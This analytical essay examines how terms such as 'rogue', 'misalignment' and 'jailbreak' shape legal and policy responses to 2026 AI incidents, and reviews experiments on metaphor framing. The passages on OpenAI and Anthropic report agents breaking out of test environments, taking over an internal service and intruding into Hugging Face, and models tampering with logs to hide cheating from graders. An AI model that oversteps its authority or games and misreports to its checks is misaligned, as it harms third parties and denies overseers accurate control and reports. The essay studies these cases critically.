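*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, uses "rogue" in a less sinister sense, for an agent that exceeds its authority while pursuing a legitimate goal, without malice. Most of the 2026 cases fit that definition, but newspaper readers are more likely to imagine a machine that has turned on its makers. Anthropic found no evidence that Claude had goals beyond its assigned task or had tried to evade oversight. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) quotes an opposing view of OpenAI's case, that it was "human hubris, not rogue AI", since people had decided to disable the safeguards.

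### Whose intent?

The CFAA punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization. A person who did what OpenAI's agents did would probably face prosecution. An Above the Law article found nearly every element of the crime in OpenAI's announcement. The models had sought access on purpose, and the article cites scholars who would judge intent by how a system functions, not by whether it has a mind. But nobody can imprison a model, and OpenAI had tried to keep its models contained.

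Alston & Bird considers three situations. If someone tells an agent to hack, the agent is an instrument and that person's intent counts. If someone gives a vague order to an agent with known hacking skills, a court may ask whether the break-in was foreseeable, or whether the person deliberately avoided finding out what the agent was doing. If the agent does something nobody anticipated or allowed, prosecutors will struggle to prove intent, unless the company had ignored warnings.

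OpenAI had warnings. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the hacking exercises, but they decided not to stop the run. On July 5 they discovered that the agents had taken control of an internal service. They took it offline, made repairs and resumed the exercises on July 7, a day before agents reached the internet by another route. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. This looks like misjudgement, since the staff were trying to close the gaps, but anyone suing the company would certainly cite it.

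Cohen and colleagues suggest that prosecutors might rely on recklessness instead. One CFAA offence covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". A court might well find it reckless to run a skilled hacking model with its safeguards off and a possible route to the outside. But recklessness in this offence applies only to the damage, so prosecutors would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

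Their comparison with Robert Morris's 1988 worm has the same weakness. The worm spread without further direction from Morris, but he had designed it to enter strangers' computers, whereas OpenAI had put up barriers to prevent that.

An executive order of June 2, 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but it creates no new offence. In civil cases, a California law generally stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability solely because the system acted autonomously.

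### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent can also do exactly what its user asks and still be unwelcome. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity that it did not authorize such agents, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* explains that she relied on a Ninth Circuit case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Under that decision, a platform can withdraw a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords with it.

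The order did not take effect while Perplexity appealed. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) quotes the company's argument that Congress had meant to prevent "breaking and entering", the phrase that had helped hiQ in its case against LinkedIn.

On August 4 the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on a different ground. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges held that this means a person, while the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". *Tool or Intruder* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions in return, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The judges therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon.

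The word "tool" obliged the judges to look for a person behind the software, but it did not settle who that person was. It might have been Perplexity if the company's own servers had contacted Amazon. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, because Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary users to criminal charges.

The Ninth Circuit judges stressed that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The law firm ZwillGen notes that they did not decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorization. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the ruling, but Eric Goldman, commenting on the same page, wondered where it leaves users, since Amazon might sue them if they are the ones who access its site. A footnote in the opinion confirms that Amazon can still regulate users through its terms of service.

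Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. MLex (2026) quotes Amazon's warning about the "rogue actions and unintended consequences" of AI agents, and Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* quotes its description of Perplexity's tool, Comet, as "uniquely reckless". Amazon objected that Comet entered its store without its consent, not that Comet disobeyed the shopper, so "rogue" had acquired another meaning.

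On September 10, the appeals court again rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the complaint relies on contract law, not hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. The August ruling depended on how the product worked, so a dispute over those facts could matter. Amazon had also begun to block Meta's assistant, Muse, whose users saw a notice about an "unauthorized AI agent".

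The ruling does little to help OpenAI. If an agent is a tool, somebody must be using it, and OpenAI itself, not a customer, was running the agents that entered Hugging Face. A court that followed this reasoning could treat OpenAI as the one that accessed Hugging Face, but would still have to decide whether the access was intentional.

### When an incident counts as "loss of control"

California's incident-reporting law, SB 53, uses another term. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, normally within 15 days. One type is a loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury". The Act does not define loss of control, but the companies disclosed no deaths or injuries from these incidents, so none of them qualified under this heading, however the term is defined.

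Another type comes closer, covering a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tampered with their outputs or logs to hide cheating from automated graders, but found little evidence that they had tried to fool human reviewers. The exception for tests might not apply, because ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception. It is debatable whether fooling a grader amounts to subverting a developer's monitoring, and whether the risk was great enough. Anthropic's four cases probably fall outside this type, because the company found no concealment in them.

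The EU's Code of Practice describes loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists misalignment as one possible source. OpenAI could shut its agents down once it understood what they were doing. But it was hardly directing them reliably, because they had been on the internet since July 8 and the company did not link them to the Hugging Face intrusion until July 20.

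Under the Code, however, this definition mainly determines which risks a company must assess. Companies must report serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches, for which a first report is due within five days. The intrusion at Hugging Face looks like such a breach whether or not anyone lost control. How the Code treats the research prototype is less certain, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

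### Is "misalignment" the right word?

"Misalignment" is a useful term if it names a cause that researchers can test, as Anthropic did in its investigation. The company changed the evidence its models saw and reran them from particular points in the transcripts. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it mistook the internet for a simulation, clearer signs that the internet was real should have stopped it. Those signs made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

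Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it. Better instructions might therefore have helped with Opus 4.7, but probably much less with Mythos 5.

Researchers can also measure whether a fix works. In a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their real-world rate could be quite different. Still, researchers would have to define "rogue" before they could run a comparable test for it. The July diagnosis would also have let Anthropic focus more on its test environments and less on its models.

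The objection is that "misaligned" describes the model, while people made many of the decisions that led to the harm. They switched off safeguards, which is standard practice when testing what a model can do but makes secure confinement more important. None of Anthropic's prompts specified which systems were off limits. Anthropic itself believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been properly isolated. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products.

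The two explanations are compatible, because companies also decide how to train their models. OpenAI traced some of the behaviour to its own training process, which had rewarded cheating and had rewarded probing systems that were out of bounds. "Misaligned" shifts blame from the company only for readers who think the company found the model's tendencies rather than produced them.

Developers also have an advantage in deciding how an incident is explained, because they hold the transcripts. Anthropic's own staff overturned its first interpretation in less than two months. Outside investigators have had some access. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Anthropic has agreed to an initial eight-week investigation by METR and to let its employees share confidential information.

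## What experiments show about wording and policy choices

It is easier to identify the remedy that a word like "rogue" or "misconfiguration" suggests than to show that people who read the word go on to prefer that remedy. Psychologists have tested whether wording affects people's choices by randomly assigning them different versions of the same text, so that a reliable difference in their answers can be attributed to the wording. The best-known of these experiments concern crime.

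### The beast and the virus

For *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students at two Californian universities a short report on crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, and the other half that it was "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. Both versions said that reported crimes had risen from 46,177 to more than 55,000 in three years, and murders from 330 to over 500. The students then wrote what Addison should do.

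The two psychologists had already asked 28 other people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus. These people wanted to hunt down and cage or kill the beast, and to trace the virus to its source and stop it from spreading. If these ideas carry over to crime, calling it a beast should make people favour police and prisons, and calling it a virus should make them favour social reform, such as better schools and less poverty. As predicted, among the students who made a usable suggestion, 74% of the "beast" group favoured enforcement, compared with 56% of the "virus" group, though most people in both groups still wanted enforcement.

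Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran four online experiments to find out how the effect worked. Changing a single word ("Crime is a beast" or "Crime is a virus") produced a similar gap, 71% to 54%. But when people were only prompted to think about beasts or viruses, by naming a synonym for one of the words before reading a report that contained neither, the two groups gave almost identical answers.

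In another version, people chose one of four subjects to investigate before giving advice. Of those who had read "beast", 40% chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of those who had read "virus". This difference disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence of the text instead of the first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor affects how people understand what they read next. For example, the text mentions the city's weakened "defense systems", which could suggest either a guard or an immune system.

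Hardly any of the students noticed the metaphor's influence. When they underlined the part of the report that had influenced them most, only 3% chose the metaphor. Nearly all the others chose the crime figures, which were the same in both versions.

### The disputed follow-up

In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), Thibodeau and Boroditsky had people choose from a fixed list of policies, and the gap shrank to 11 points. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers questioned that result in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). The earlier experiments had compared the metaphors only with each other, so Steen and colleagues added a plain version, "Crime is a problem". They also wrote versions without other phrases that could extend the metaphor, such as "defense systems", and in two of their four experiments they asked for people's preferences both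 before and after reading.

None of the four experiments, the largest of which had 1,026 participants, found an effect of the metaphor. Reading about rising crime made people favour enforcement more, but by about the same amount whichever word they had read.

| Experiment | People | Chose enforcement after "beast" | After "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, open question, several metaphorical phrases | 485 | 74% | 56% |
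| 2011, open question, one word changed | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| 2013, list of policies | 939 | 42% | 31% |
| Steen and colleagues' largest, list of five policies | 1,026 | 53% | 55% |
| 2015, two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% |

(In Steen and colleagues' experiment, 56% of those who read "problem" chose enforcement.)

The last row comes from Thibodeau and Boroditsky's reply to Steen and colleagues, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They argued that the dispute depended on how one item in the list was classified, a proposal for neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach. In 2011 people had rated it 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), so Steen and colleagues counted it as enforcement. By 2014 the average rating had fallen to 37, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, both in Steen and colleagues' data and in their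 own new experiment. With that change, "beast" readers were about 5 percentage points more likely than "virus" readers to choose enforcement in both datasets.

This reply is only partly convincing. Under the old classification, the same combined data showed a significant effect in the opposite direction, so which metaphor seemed to make people tougher on crime depended on how one ambiguous item was classified. The new ratings are a good reason to reclassify it, but Thibodeau and Boroditsky made the change after the disappointing result appeared. Their experiment with only two options, more street patrols or school reform, is better evidence because it left the item out. It found a gap of nearly 8 points, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the metaphor made no difference.

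A small effect could be consistent with both sides' results. Steen and colleagues' largest experiment had about 340 people for each wording, so it had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a 5-point gap in people's first choices. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also lowered their estimate. In 2011 they reported that the metaphor made a bigger difference than political party, but in 2015 they reported a difference of 5 to 7 points for the metaphor and 10 to 20 for being a Republican.

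They also objected that "problem" is not neutral, because people in a separate survey thought it made crime sound much less severe than "beast" or "virus" did. This matters when replacing a loaded policy term with a plain one, since the plain term will have connotations too. The objection does not explain why Steen and colleagues found no difference between "beast" and "virus".

A German replication by Christmann and Göhring (2016), *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, did little to settle the matter. They considered it successful, but the difference was significant only when they excluded the 26% of answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally and tested only for a difference in the predicted direction. When they counted those answers as the original study had, the difference was no longer significant. Their 115 participants were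 too few to detect a small effect.

### The average over many experiments

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies with a total of 34,783 participants. Each study compared a political message that used a metaphor with one that did not. On average, the metaphor moved people in the intended direction by 0.11 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). If half the public supported a policy described in plain words, a shift of that size would raise support to about 54%.

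The average combines two kinds of study with very different results. When researchers changed only the words, the effect was 0.04, which would raise support from 50% to less than 52%. The effect was 0.22 when the whole message followed a metaphorical idea, as in a news story that treats an election as a military campaign and discusses only the candidates' tactics. Such a story may contain no military words. It also gives readers different information from ordinary coverage, so part of the larger effect may come from the information and not the metaphor. Similarly, an article about whether China or the United States is ahead in AI relies on the idea of a race even if it never uses the word, so deleting "race" from a speech would not remove the idea.

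Metaphors affected people's beliefs more than their support for policies. They had no clear effect on people's intentions, and none of the 91 studies measured actual political behaviour. Studies in journals reported larger effects (0.13) than dissertations, conference papers and book chapters did (0.05). That difference could be due to chance, but weak results may also be less likely to reach a journal. An earlier review, Sopory and Dillard's *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (2002), reported a correlation of 0.07 between metaphor and attitudes, or about 0.14 standard deviations.

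These averages might understate the effect of metaphors in politics. Brugman and colleagues had to leave out the original beast and virus experiments, which had no plain version, and two opposed metaphors may differ from each other more than either differs from plain language. Experimenters may also choose mild examples. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that the metaphors scholars pick out in real political texts are typically more negative and extreme than those researchers test. Real metaphors also recur for years. But in real debates somebody usually offers a rival description, as the defence did when prosecutors compared AT&T's website to a house.

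### An experiment on "jailbreak"

Neither the crime experiments nor the studies collected by Brugman and colleagues, which end in 2017, tested "jailbreak" or "rogue" as a description of what happened with a chatbot or an AI agent. Some studies of metaphor in AI policy classify the language in texts without measuring its effect on anyone. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026), for example, sorted 685 metaphors from a database into common themes, checked them against 82 earlier studies and identified 49 types that researchers and journalists could use to label metaphors in AI debates. Stone calls strategically chosen metaphors "highly persuasive" and warns that talk of a race could favour speed over safety. The warning is plausible, but a list of types cannot confirm it, and "highly persuasive" is hard to reconcile with an average effect of 0.11.

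A direct test could use the facts of the Fable 5 dispute. Participants would read a short news report about a fictional AI model that had produced code for exploiting a software flaw, despite a filter meant to prevent this. In the first sentence, half would read that testers had found "a jailbreak", and half that they had found "a request that the filter missed". Within each group, half would also read that several older models could write the same code, and half that no other model could. Everyone would then choose whether to leave the model available, require a patch, limit it to approved users or withdraw it.

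An experiment that varies both the word "jailbreak" and whether comparable models exist can compare their effects. If "jailbreak" raised support for withdrawal by 5 points and the absence of comparable models raised it by 30, officials could worry less about vocabulary and more about getting the facts about comparable models right. It would be more troubling if people who read "jailbreak" ignored whether such models existed.

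The neighbourhood watch dispute shows why the researchers should decide beforehand which responses count as strict. They would also need about 1,600 readers of each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in strict responses from 50% to 55%, and several times more to find out whether the word changes how people weigh the fact.

"Rogue" would be harder to test fairly. "Rogue" and "misconfigured" imply different causes, so readers who respond differently to them may be using that information. Every version of the text would have to state the same cause (for instance, that staff had left an internet connection open and the model had used it) and change only the label for the event.

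### Officials are not survey readers

Any one word should have less effect on officials than on the participants in the 2011 online crime experiments, who earned $1.60 for five or six minutes' work on a fictional city. Lutnick had lawyers, intelligence agencies and a political history with Anthropic. Legislators hear from lobbyists who prefer different words, and judges receive briefs from two sides that each attack the other's comparison. Strong prior opinions may also weaken the effect. In the experiments, Republicans' answers matched the metaphor 49% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

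Wording could still matter even when officials have staff and time. The metaphor in Addison affected what people chose to investigate, and officials constantly make such choices. An official briefed about a "jailbreak" may ask for a patch date, while one briefed about an overcautious filter may ask whether the request was dangerous. Their staff would then prepare careful answers to different questions. This is a guess about officials based on online volunteers, but researchers could test it by giving civil servants two versions of a briefing and recording what further information they request.

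The finding that readers did not notice the metaphor is also a problem for historians. Officials affected by a word may sincerely give other reasons for their decisions, so the word may have had an effect even if they never mention it. Branch's study of security documents can show when "domain" became the standard term, but not what the officers would have decided without it.

Wording could also affect policy through voters, since politicians care what the public wants. A shift of a few points could matter on a closely divided question, though events and party loyalty usually move opinion further. An average shift of 5 points among hundreds of readers cannot explain a particular ruling, such as the 2–1 decision against Anthropic, because it does not show whether a word changed one judge's mind.

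### When nobody has to be persuaded

A word in a statute can have a large effect without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose a law requires companies to withdraw an AI model within a day of any "jailbreak", which it defines as a prompt that obtains content the company's filters were meant to block. A user gets a model to explain a harmless piece of code that an overcautious filter was meant to block. The company must withdraw the model, even if the company, the regulator and the judge all think the incident trivial and dislike the word. If the law instead required that the content give the user "substantially more help than other available tools", the company would not have to withdraw the model.

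The beast and virus experiments measure which policies people want, so they do not show how a definition determines what the law requires. For example, the two courts that disagreed about Anthropic's "supply chain risk" label applied different definitions of it.

A metaphor could still influence drafting, when a few people choose the terms that bind everyone else. An experiment could test this more directly than an opinion survey by asking trained legislative drafters to write an offence covering misuse of computers. Half would receive a memo comparing the conduct to breaking into a building, and half a memo comparing it to using a tool to commit fraud, the two models that Congress had before it in 1984. Other lawyers, who had not seen the memos, would then apply each draft to the same cases: a stranger who guesses a password, a clerk who looks up a neighbour's bank balance, and a student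 who copies public pages. If the drafts written after the break-in memo covered the clerk and the student more often, the metaphor would have changed who counts as a criminal, even if everyone involved held the same views about crime.
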